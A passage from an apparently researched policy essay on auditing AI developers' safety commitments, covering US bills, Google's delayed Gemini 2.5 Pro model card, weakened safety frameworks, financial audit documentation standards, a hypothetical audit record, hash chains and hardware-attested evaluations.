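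Hassabis's proposal is mainly for testing models, which would not show whether a company kept its promises. But a standards body could also write the criteria that Illinois lacks and accredit the auditors who apply them. Most major developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but according to another Lawfare article, the Forum has no statutory authority, mandatory membership or government oversight. Without these, a developer that disliked the criteria could leave.

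The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects to the FINRA model on constitutional grounds. US courts limit how far a private body can use government power without supervision, and in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body could probably avoid the most serious constitutional problems by leaving penalties to a government agency. Keeping the body independent of the industry would be harder. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so few of them matter much to its budget, but if six developers funded an AI body equally, each would provide a sixth of its income.

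### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require an annual audit of large developers in wording close to the Illinois Act's, including its ban on financial interests. Its six sponsors include two California members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Scott Peters, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill.

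The bill improves on Illinois's law. A federal official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which would make it harder for a company to pass an audit by promising very little. The biggest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Illinois does not require an adequacy review.

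Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model passes this test. The bill does give verifiers a reason to be strict, because the government must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to act.

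The bill would also stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk audit requirements on developers, and Trahan's summary names the Illinois law as a target. Congress looks unlikely to pass the bill soon, but if it did, Illinois's audits might never begin. The House referred the bill to two committees in July. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

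### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Illinois, California and the federal bill all let the developer choose its auditor and pay the fee. There are two main alternatives.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-paid | The developer | The developer | The auditor wants the developer to hire it again. |
| Pooled | A shared body | All developers, through a common fund | A few developers supply most of the money. |
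| Regulator-assigned | A government agency | The developer, or all developers through a levy | The agency may choose badly or for political reasons. |

Having the developer pay the auditor is the quickest arrangement to set up, and it lets the developer pick an auditor who understands its systems. But many AI assessors are small, and Tech Policy Press warns that they can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result does little about this, because an auditor who depends on next year's contract still has a reason to reach the findings the client wants.

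A common fund removes that pressure only if developers can no longer choose their auditors. Otherwise, auditors would still compete to please developers, even though the fund paid them.

There is good evidence from another field that both changes together can work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues instead assigned auditors at random to about half the factories in their sample, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

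The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Remeasuring the smoke from a chimney is also easier than repeating a judgment about whether a developer "substantially complied". And far fewer people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, so an agency that assigned them at random might often pick someone with a conflict of interest. The agency could instead choose from a short list of qualified auditors, after letting the developer object to any of them for stated reasons.

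Illinois would not need a new fund for this, because the Act already charges each large frontier developer a share of the state's cost of administering the law. Legislators could add the auditors' fees to that charge and have the state hire the auditors.

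## Why companies cannot produce the evidence

Auditors may find that the evidence they need does not exist, regardless of who chooses and pays them. The company may have broken its promise, but there are four other possible explanations, and all five look much the same to an outsider. An auditor who can read the company's files and question its staff has a better chance of telling them apart.

| What happened | What the auditor sees | What sets it apart | Example |
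|---|---|---|---|
| The company did not keep the promise. | Good records of everything except the promised work | An admission, or dated records that rule the work out | Delphia admitted that it had never used the client data it advertised using. |
| It kept the promise but made no record. | Staff who describe the work consistently, and no documents | Traces in systems with another purpose, such as invoices and scheduler logs | Zalando may have met some duties for which its auditors found too little evidence. |
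| It has a record but cannot show it. | A summary or a redacted copy | Someone bound to secrecy can read the original. | Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. |
| The promise was too vague to test. | Full records that could support opposite verdicts | Competent auditors with the same files disagree about what the company promised. | OpenAI's 20% pledge; the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute |
| The company changed the promise before anyone checked. | Compliance with the current text | A dated copy of the earlier text | OpenAI made a commitment to outside access optional. |

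The hardest distinction for an auditor to draw is between a promise that a company broke and one that it kept but didn't record. A missing record is stronger evidence of a broken promise if the company usually keeps good records. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 90% chance that a company tested a certain model, but then finds no test results. If the company files its results 95% of the time, the auditor should now put the chance that nobody tested the model at 69%. If it files them only half the time, that chance is 18%. Careless filing therefore protects a company that broke its promise, and makes it harder for a company that kept its promise to prove it.

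### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same release. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, it advertised that the model beat rivals by "meaningful margins" but did not publish a model card, the developer's description of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

Ten months earlier, Google and 15 other companies had signed a set of voluntary commitments at an AI summit in Seoul, which the British and South Korean governments hosted. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Three of the numbered commitments matter here:

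- **I:** assess a model's risks before deploying it.
- **VII:** be open with the public about how the company carries out its commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
- **VIII:** explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks.

The text sets no deadline for publishing anything about a particular model, and it does not define deployment.

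On April 2 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that staff had tested the division's latest Gemini model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, write that the company did not answer when they asked whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said the model card was missing because the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish one at the full launch. According to TIME, Google had already made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

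Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on April 16, 22 days after the model's release. In it, Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who saw two possible reasons for the card's lack of detail. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have decided to hold back the results until the full launch. Nobody outside Google could tell which was true. Google said any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

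On April 28, Google expanded the card to 17 pages and included results from tests for dangerous abilities. In the May 9 version, Google reported that the model had not reached any level at which it might pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. But the model had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and Google was planning to test more often in response.

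### Did an "experimental" release count?

There is a reasonable case for testing an unfinished model on a limited number of people and writing the full report once the model has stopped changing. But a release to hundreds of millions of people is hard to call limited, and labeling a model experimental doesn't deter people who want to misuse it. Google's model cards also weaken the distinction. The April card was for a "Preview" version, but Google renamed that model "Experimental (03-25)" in a footnote to the May card. The April card therefore described the model that people had been using since March.

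Even if the release counted as deployment, Google may have kept commitment I, which requires a company to assess the risks before deployment but doesn't require it to publish the assessment by then. The campaign group PauseAI seems to accept this. In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, it accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of commitment I, but of explicitly violating commitment VIII by not saying whether governments had taken part in the testing.

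On August 29, 2025, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They argued that calling a publicly available model "experimental" did not release Google from its obligations. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, lists what they asked Google to do:

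- define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible
- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every release
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the dates

With these changes, an auditor could test the promise by comparing a few dates.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It told TIME that "as part of our development process" its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after March 25, so AISI's findings could not have influenced the decision to release it. The two statements can both be true, because Google kept developing the model after that date, but many readers would take the first to mean that AISI had tested the model before its release.

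Under the Seoul commitments, companies consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so late access for AISI did not in itself break the commitments. Access had also been a problem earlier. At a 2023 summit, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given AISI the agreed access.

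Google's conduct therefore needs three separate verdicts. The commitments were too vague to show that the model card was late. Google probably broke its promise on outside testers for five months, since it must have known who they were and did not name them, even when reporters asked. The verdict on testing before release depends on records that only Google has. Google wrote that its tests of the earlier Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach the dangerous levels. An auditor would want to know which tests of 2.5 itself staff had finished by March 25.

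Other companies behaved similarly that year. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, its online research tool, 22 days after release. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model". PauseAI's UK director told TIME that the group focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

### Causes inside companies

The best-documented reason for missing evidence is that nobody inside the company is responsible for the promise. Each team can then assume that another is keeping the records. The SEC found that nobody was responsible at Delphia, and by one account nobody at OpenAI set a metric for its computing pledge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a study of nine AI companies, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The companies that signed in Seoul had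 promised to assign roles and responsibilities for their commitments.

Reorganisations and departures are also well documented, but we can only infer their effect on records. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team less than a year after making the four-year computing pledge. Some knowledge of the pledge was probably lost, but there is no public evidence of what happened to the team's files.

The idea that communications staff write safety promises without asking engineers how anyone could prove them is also an inference. A spokesperson and a head of product gave Google's explanations for the missing model card, but that does not show who wrote or checked them. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June report, so such staff have some influence over safety statements. An auditor could find out more by asking for the drafts of a promise and the names of the people who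 approved it.

Short log retention is probably another cause, although none of the cases examined so far depended on a deleted log. If a company deletes detailed logs after 90 days, an auditor who arrives on December 31 will find none from before October 2, so those from a February launch will be gone. Companies have ordinary reasons to delete logs, including storage costs and privacy laws that discourage keeping customers' conversations longer than necessary.

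### Records that could be used in court

A company may also avoid creating records because they could be used against it in court. In the United States, each side in a lawsuit can usually demand the other's relevant documents. If someone uses a model to cause harm, the most damaging document its developer could hold is a memo in which a safety researcher warned of that danger and a manager decided to launch anyway. If the two had only talked, the victims' lawyers would have to rely on what the researcher and manager remembered. A cautious company lawyer might therefore tell staff to raise such concerns in person, or to send them to a lawyer so that the company can claim legal privilege.

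The claim that AI developers' lawyers give this advice about safety is an inference, but courts have documented something similar in antitrust cases. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats for a case brought by Epic Games. Google's system deleted one-to-one chats after 24 hours by default. In 2024 the judge in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business wrote that the company had trained its employees not to create "bad" evidence. Neither case shows that Google's safety teams avoid keeping records.

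Courts can punish a company for destroying documents once it expects a lawsuit, but usually not for failing to create them. Whether a lack of records helps or hurts the company depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the FTC's substantiation rule, a company without evidence for its claim loses, so its lawyers will want thorough records. In an ordinary injury lawsuit, the victim has to prove that the company was careless, and sparse records can make that harder.

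Good records can also protect a careful developer by showing that it looked for a danger and took reasonable steps against it. But lawyers have to advise the company before anyone knows whether the records will help or hurt it. Unless a law or contract requires the company to keep certain records, the safest advice may be to write down as little as possible.

### Promises that change before anyone checks

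A company with excellent records can still leave an auditor with nothing to test if it has changed its promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic, for example, had moved from committing to pause towards committing to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.

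By June 3, the institute had gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It gave this evidence to seven outside experts, who graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of the experts share its concerns. The French developer Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models.

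These are fair reasons to be cautious about the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Its study can therefore show that the pledges became weaker on paper, but not whether any company would have paused under the old ones.

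Zhu (2026) measured such changes more systematically in *Silent Revision*, comparing 12 pairs of successive safety frameworks from seven companies, commitment by commitment. A change counted if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, who had to act or how firmly it bound the company. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If those count as changes too, the 75% falls to just under half.

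For eight of the revisions, the company published its own account of what had changed, such as a list or a blog post. A reader relying on these accounts could have identified only 140 of the 392 changes. The companies mentioned another 134 in general terms and left out 118. Readers would have missed 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

Google DeepMind, for instance, had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research ("e.g. 2x") compared with the pace in 2020–2024. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. OpenAI's early framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only an optional clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not include this change in its 12-item list of changes.

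Zhu used Claude models for much of the sorting, and no other person repeated it independently. When Zhu had other models check a sample, most disagreements were about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The exact share of unannounced changes is therefore less certain than the finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them. Zhu does not conclude that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write the accounts of these changes may be more eager to describe what they have added.

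An auditor who reads only the current policy will miss earlier changes to it. The version number may not reveal them either, because Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced with altered text under the same label or web address. Two of those replacements materially changed a commitment. To check a February launch against the policy, an auditor needs a copy saved that month.

### When secrecy or a change is justified

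The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold evidence that is too dangerous to publish, but companies should still share more detailed information with trusted bodies, such as their own governments, where appropriate. A company that invokes secrecy should therefore be able to name someone who has seen the evidence in confidence. This exception does little to excuse Google for not naming its testers in April 2025. Google named AISI and three others that August without apparent harm, so it could have named them in April unless its contracts prevented it.

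New knowledge can also justify a new policy. The companies that wrote the first safety frameworks in 2023 were guessing about abilities that no model yet had, so some of their tests and thresholds were bound to be badly chosen. A developer may also decide that if it paused alone, a less careful rival would take the lead and nobody would be safer. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected that all the developers now excuse themselves from strict rules if their competitors don't follow similar ones, which the institute thinks encourages a race to the bottom. That objection is about whether the policies are good enough. Even if a company is right to change its promise, it can still owe the public a clear account of the change.

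The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach but require them to be open about it and give their reasons in public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Anthropic explained why it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. By contrast, xAI gave no clear justification when it replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" show them unredacted documents. Zhu found no published account of any of xAI's four revisions, so xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments, appears to have broken this requirement.

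Dates can help an auditor judge whether a company relaxed a threshold because it had learned something or because it expected to fail a test. If it relaxed the threshold in January and a model crossed the old one in March, new knowledge may well explain the change. If staff already had the model's results when they relaxed the threshold, the company should have to show that it would have made the change anyway.

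## What an audit record should contain

Dated records can also settle disagreements inside a company. On May 6, 2026, lawyers in Musk's case against OpenAI played a video deposition by Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. She testified that Sam Altman was not telling the truth when he told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviews models before release (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

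Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, and found that he and Altman gave different accounts. She sent the model to the board to be safe. Her testimony is therefore about a false report of an approval, not a model that skipped its review.

Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, gave a similar account, according to the Business Insider article *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. She identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and connected the episode to a launch in India, which other press accounts treat as a separate incident. People often confuse details when they describe events from years earlier, which is a good reason to record events as they happen.

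OpenAI played down the episode before the trial. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that the company's broader answer was that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor of his own company, xAI. Tech Brew's *Altman’s day in court* reports that Musk's lawyer cited Murati's testimony when he cross-examined Altman, and that Altman's lawyers objected to the lawyer's tactics in a later brief. None of this shows whether the legal department had cleared the model, and neither does the verdict in OpenAI's favour.

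Murati reportedly asked Kwon about this on Slack, and he replied that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. If so, a written record of the episode exists, but it shows only that Kwon knew of no such approval.

A written exemption would have settled the matter at the time. It would name the model, the rule that normally requires models to go to the board, the reason the rule did not apply, the lawyer who decided this, and the date. If OpenAI had required the responsible lawyer to sign every exemption before it took effect, Murati could have looked for the entry, found none and sent the model to the board without having to decide which colleague to believe. Such a record would not have shown what Altman said to her, or whether he lied or misunderstood, but the release would no longer have depended on those questions.

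### The test that financial auditors use

Financial auditors have the same problem, because an audit opinion has little value if nobody can see the evidence behind it. Most countries follow an international standard on audit documentation, ISA 230. The UK's regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, publishes it with British additions as *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025). In the United States, the rules are in *AS 1215*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies.

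Under both standards, an experienced auditor who knows the industry but had no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file alone what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The file must also show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when.

The standards require auditors to identify the items they tested precisely enough that a stranger could pull out the same ones. For example, auditors might write that they took every 40th invoice from October to December, starting with number 452. Under the American standard, they must also keep significant information that contradicts their conclusion and record what they did about it. A team member who disagrees with the conclusion should put the disagreement in the file.

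Under both standards, auditors' word is not enough to show that they did work missing from the file, although they may explain orally what a document means. By this test, Altman's statement that the lawyers had cleared the model would not count without a document to support it.

The Financial Reporting Council considers it neither necessary nor practicable for auditors to document every judgment, and the standards let them leave out superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. This exception is less suitable for a company's record of its promises, because an old draft may explain an unclear clause.

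### Retention and late changes

An auditor can still undermine a good audit file by removing material from it later, so both standards set a date after which nobody may remove anything.

| | PCAOB | ISA 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for completing the file | 14 days after the auditor releases the report | 60 days after the date of the report, in the UK |
| How long the auditor keeps it | At least seven years | Ordinarily at least five years |
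| Deletions after completion | Forbidden | Forbidden until the retention period ends |
| Additions after completion | Allowed, with the date, the person's name and the reason | Allowed, with the reason, who made and reviewed the change, and when |

The seven-year retention period comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The five-year period comes from Learnsignal's training guide, *ISA 230 Audit Documentation*. The American deadline for completing the record was 45 days before regulators shortened it (Federal Register, 2024). A shorter deadline leaves less time for rewriting. The Financial Reporting Council also says that notes written after the work are likely to be less accurate than notes written during it.

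Auditors have broken these rules. The Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016) describes a PCAOB alert about auditors who improperly altered their papers in connection with inspections. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, including that it altered past audit work after obtaining stolen information about which audits the PCAOB would inspect.

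Late additions are legitimate because people forget to file things. The rules only prevent an auditor from presenting a document written in September as one written in June.

### Company records and working papers

The auditing standards ISA 230 and AS 1215 govern the auditor's working papers. The company keeps a separate audit record, which must exist before the audit begins. If an auditor checks whether staff correctly handled a sample of 59 monitoring alerts, the company's record contains the alerts and what staff did about each one. In the working papers, the auditor explains how they chose the sample, what they saw in each alert and what they concluded.

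An auditor's file and a developer's own records cannot replace each other. The Financial Reporting Council lets auditors copy a company's contracts and other documents into their file, but warns that the file is no substitute for the company's accounting records. If a developer never recorded who approved a release, the auditor can only record that they searched, found nothing and heard certain explanations. If the auditor keeps no papers, a developer could change its records after the audit and nobody could show what they used to contain. The Illinois audit law does not address this problem.

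An experienced model evaluator who has never worked for the company should be able to tell from the audit record what the company promised, what its staff did, and whether the two match. This test comes from financial auditing and carries over well, although the law specifies which accounting records companies must keep and there is no comparable standard for records of safety promises.

### Ten fields

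A record that passes this test needs at least ten fields for each promise and each occasion on which it falls due.

| Field | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Promise | The exact words, the document and version they come from, and a saved copy |
| Interpretation | What any unclear words mean, who decided, and when |
| Owner | The one person responsible for keeping the promise |
| Criteria | The testable conditions that count as keeping it |
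| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the exact model, and when outsiders first used it |
| Evidence | Each item, with its date, the person or system it came from, and where to find the original |
| Decision and dissent | Who decided what, on what grounds, and who disagreed |
| Exceptions | Every condition missed or waived, and who allowed it |
| Sign-off | Who signed, when, and what the signature certifies |
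| Access and retention | Who may read which parts, and how long the company keeps them |

The interpretation is worth little if someone writes it after seeing the results. No company can foresee every ambiguity, so some interpretations will come late. For these, the entry should record whether the person who chose the interpretation already knew the test results.

Naming one owner prevents the confusion that the SEC found at Delphia. When the owner leaves or the company reorganises, the record should name the successor and give the date of the handover. A four-year pledge such as OpenAI's could easily have three or four owners in succession.

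Companies will find the dissent field the hardest to fill in honestly because of the legal risk, but later readers learn the most from it. It should cover rejected requests for more testing and the reasons for rejecting them, much as Facebook's 2020 order does for privacy safeguards.

An audit record should have separate sign-offs for its accuracy and for approval of the release, which companies tend to combine. Someone who opposed the release can then still confirm that the record is accurate.

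For a promise not to release dangerous models, the evidence field lists every model released, who received it, and why it was safe enough to release.

### An invented release

In this hypothetical audit record, a developer releases a model called Heron on June 8, 2027, after promising to run six tests for dangerous abilities.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Promise | "Before we release a model, we will run every test in Appendix B on it." Safety framework, version 2.3, January 11, 2027. Copy attached. |
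| Interpretation | March 1, 2027: "release" means first use by anyone outside the company, including previews. "It" means the exact build released, so a build with further training needs new tests. |
| Owner | J. Moss, head of testing |
| Criteria | Staff finish all six tests on the released build, and Moss signs the results, before first outside use. |
| Model version | Heron, build 15. Fingerprint begins 9c41. First outside use: June 8, 10:00, from the log of the system that grants access. |
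| Evidence | Five reports on build 15, dated May 24 to June 3, from the testing system. One report on cyberattack ability, dated May 19, for build 14. |
| Decision and dissent | June 7: A. Brandt, chief safety officer, approved the release because build 15 had only a little more training than build 14. Moss disagreed in writing. The extra training was on computer code, which could make the model better at cyberattacks, and a new test would take four days. |
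| Exceptions | **Failed:** nobody ran the cyberattack test on build 15 before release. The framework allows no exceptions. |
| Sign-off | Brandt, for the decision, June 7, 18:20. Moss, for the accuracy of the record only, June 7, 18:45. |
| Access and retention | Full record to the auditor and the board's safety committee. Results to the public, without the test questions. Kept until seven years after the company withdraws Heron. |
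| Added later | June 14, by Moss: build 15 stayed below the danger threshold in the cyberattack test. Reason for adding: staff finished the test after release. |

An outside reader can reach a verdict from this record without interviewing anyone. The company broke its promise because it ran only five of the six tests on the model it released. The model turned out to be below the threshold, which matters a good deal for public safety but does not change the verdict.

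Small changes to the record would have hidden the failure. Without a build number on each report, the auditor would have counted six tests and been satisfied. If the company had not defined "it" in March, Brandt could have argued in June that builds 14 and 15 were the same model. If Moss had replaced the May report with the June one, instead of adding the June report with a date and a reason, the record would have shown six tests on the right build.

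How long to keep an audit record is a matter of judgment. Financial auditors count the retention period from the date of their report, but a model can cause harm for as long as people use it, so it makes more sense to count from the date the company withdraws it. A company cannot withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download, so it would have to choose a fixed period.

### Making later edits visible

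The record belongs to the company, so the company could alter it later. A hash function, which calculates a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, can expose such changes with little computation. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash.

Hashing each entry separately would reveal a changed entry but not a deleted one. The company therefore links the entries in a chain, in which each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

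hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, recordᵢ is the new entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. The first entry uses an agreed starting value. Each hash depends on all the entries so far and their order.

Heron's record might have four entries. On June 7, the company sends the third hash to its auditor. In September, someone changes "failed" to "passed" in the third entry. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones, which have 64 characters.

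| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interpretation, March 1 | 7a3e | 7a3e |
| 2. Test reports, June 3 | c019 | c019 |
| 3. Release decision, June 7 | 52f8 | 1d77 |
| 4. Late test, June 14 | e6b4 | 90ac |

The company can recalculate the third and fourth hashes so that its altered chain looks consistent. The auditor can still detect the change by recalculating the chain from the entries, because the third hash is now 1d77 and the auditor received 52f8 in June. If no one outside the company has a copy of the hashes, the chain offers little protection against changes by the company itself.

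The outsider does not need to be an auditor or see any of the entries. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who proposed linking records in this way in 1991, founded the company Surety, which published a hash every week in the classified section of *The New York Times*. Forging an old record would have required changing every surviving copy of the newspaper.

The details affect how much protection the method gives:

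- The company can still rewrite anything it has added since it last sent out a hash. If it sends one only at the end of each month, it has more than three weeks to improve its account of a decision made on June 7. It should send one before each release.
- An outsider who knows that an entry must be either "passed" or "failed" could hash both and see which one fits. Adding a long random number to each entry prevents this.
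- Privacy law may oblige the company to delete some evidence, such as customers' conversations. If the chain contains only the fingerprints of those files, the company can delete them without breaking it, although nobody can check the deleted evidence afterwards.
- A company could keep two chains, one in which Heron passed and one in which it failed, and lodge them with different outsiders. It could then produce whichever suited it. The outsiders should compare the hashes they receive.

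All this takes very little computing time. Even the model's weights are manageable, since hashing a one-terabyte file at two gigabytes a second takes a little over eight minutes.

### False and missing entries

A hash chain shows only that the company has not changed its records since it sent the hash, not that the records are true or complete. If Moss's team had falsely written on June 3 that it ran the cyberattack test on build 15, the chain would have preserved the false statement. If Brandt had approved the release in a corridor and nobody had written it down, the chain would contain no record of the approval.

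Websites, for example, prove their identity with digital certificates, and public logs built on linked hashes now list almost all of these certificates. In September 2015, Google noticed in these logs that Symantec, a company that issued certificates, had created one for google.com without permission. The entry looked like any other, but Google knew it was wrong because it had never requested the certificate.

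A developer's auditor likewise needs evidence from people and systems that did not produce the record. For Heron, an outside evaluator could send its report straight to the auditor, with the fingerprint of the build it tested. Invoices from a cloud provider and logs of which jobs ran on which chips could show whether the company used any computing power for a cyberattack test in the first week of June. Customers could tell the auditor when they first got access.

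To find missing entries, the auditor can compare the record with the log of the system that grants access to models. If a company could release a model without using that system, the auditor would need another source, such as customers' bills.

Employees may be the best check on false entries. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could let its staff read a lightly redacted version of a reviewer's report under a confidentiality agreement. Their purpose is to reassure employees that the company follows its framework, but employees who ran a test would also notice errors in the record of it faster than any auditor. They would need a safe way to report those errors.

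### Attested evaluations

Hardware can make it harder to falsify one important kind of entry, the result of a test on a model. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. An attested evaluation uses one to produce a test result with a certificate of how it came about:

1. The developer loads the model into the sealed area, and the evaluator loads the test.
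2. The processor calculates fingerprints of the software, the model and the test.
3. The test runs inside the sealed area.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the fingerprints and the result, with a secret key that depends on the chip's manufacturer.
5. The auditor checks the signature, and compares the model's fingerprint with that of the model the company released.

In the Heron case, the signed statement for the cyberattack test would have carried the fingerprint of build 14, and a simple comparison of fingerprints would have exposed the mismatch. The method also lets a developer and an evaluator work together without trusting each other, because the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions both stay private. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and three colleagues built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 this way.

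Running a test in a sealed area can require little extra computing. Engineers at Phala Network, which sells this kind of secure computing, measured the slowdown on Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024. It was below 7% for typical queries to language models and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Preparing a test to run in a sealed area is probably a bigger burden than the slowdown, especially if the test gives the model tools or access to computers outside that area.

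Security is a more serious limit. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the security firm Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read data travelling between a server's processor and its memory, extracted secret keys and could then forge the signed statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and chip manufacturers generally do not promise to protect against physical attacks. But a developer that owns its data centre has that access, and in an audit it is the party with a reason to cheat. It would be safer to run the test on a machine that neither the developer nor anyone working for it can touch.

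A mathematical proof avoids the need to trust a chip, but it is much slower. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model and then proves that a particular answer came from that model, without revealing the weights. The system *zkLLM* (2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions could take 250 hours, and the most capable models are far larger. As a compromise that needs less computation, the developer can lodge a hash of all the model's answers before the auditor picks some questions at random and runs them again. The auditor has to allow for small differences, because the same model's answers can vary with the hardware.

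All these methods show that a specific model gave specific answers to a specific test. They don't show whether the test was good, whether the model performed as well as it could, or how many times the developer ran the test. A developer could run an attested test 20 times and put only the most reassuring result in its record. The sealed software could prevent this by adding each run to the hash chain as the run starts, so that the other 19 would also be recorded.

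A processor cannot attest to a conversation between a chief executive and a lawyer, so the closest equivalent for an approval like the one Murati asked about is a digital signature made with a key that only the lawyer holds. Others at the company could still claim that the legal department had cleared a model, but they could not create the signed entry themselves.
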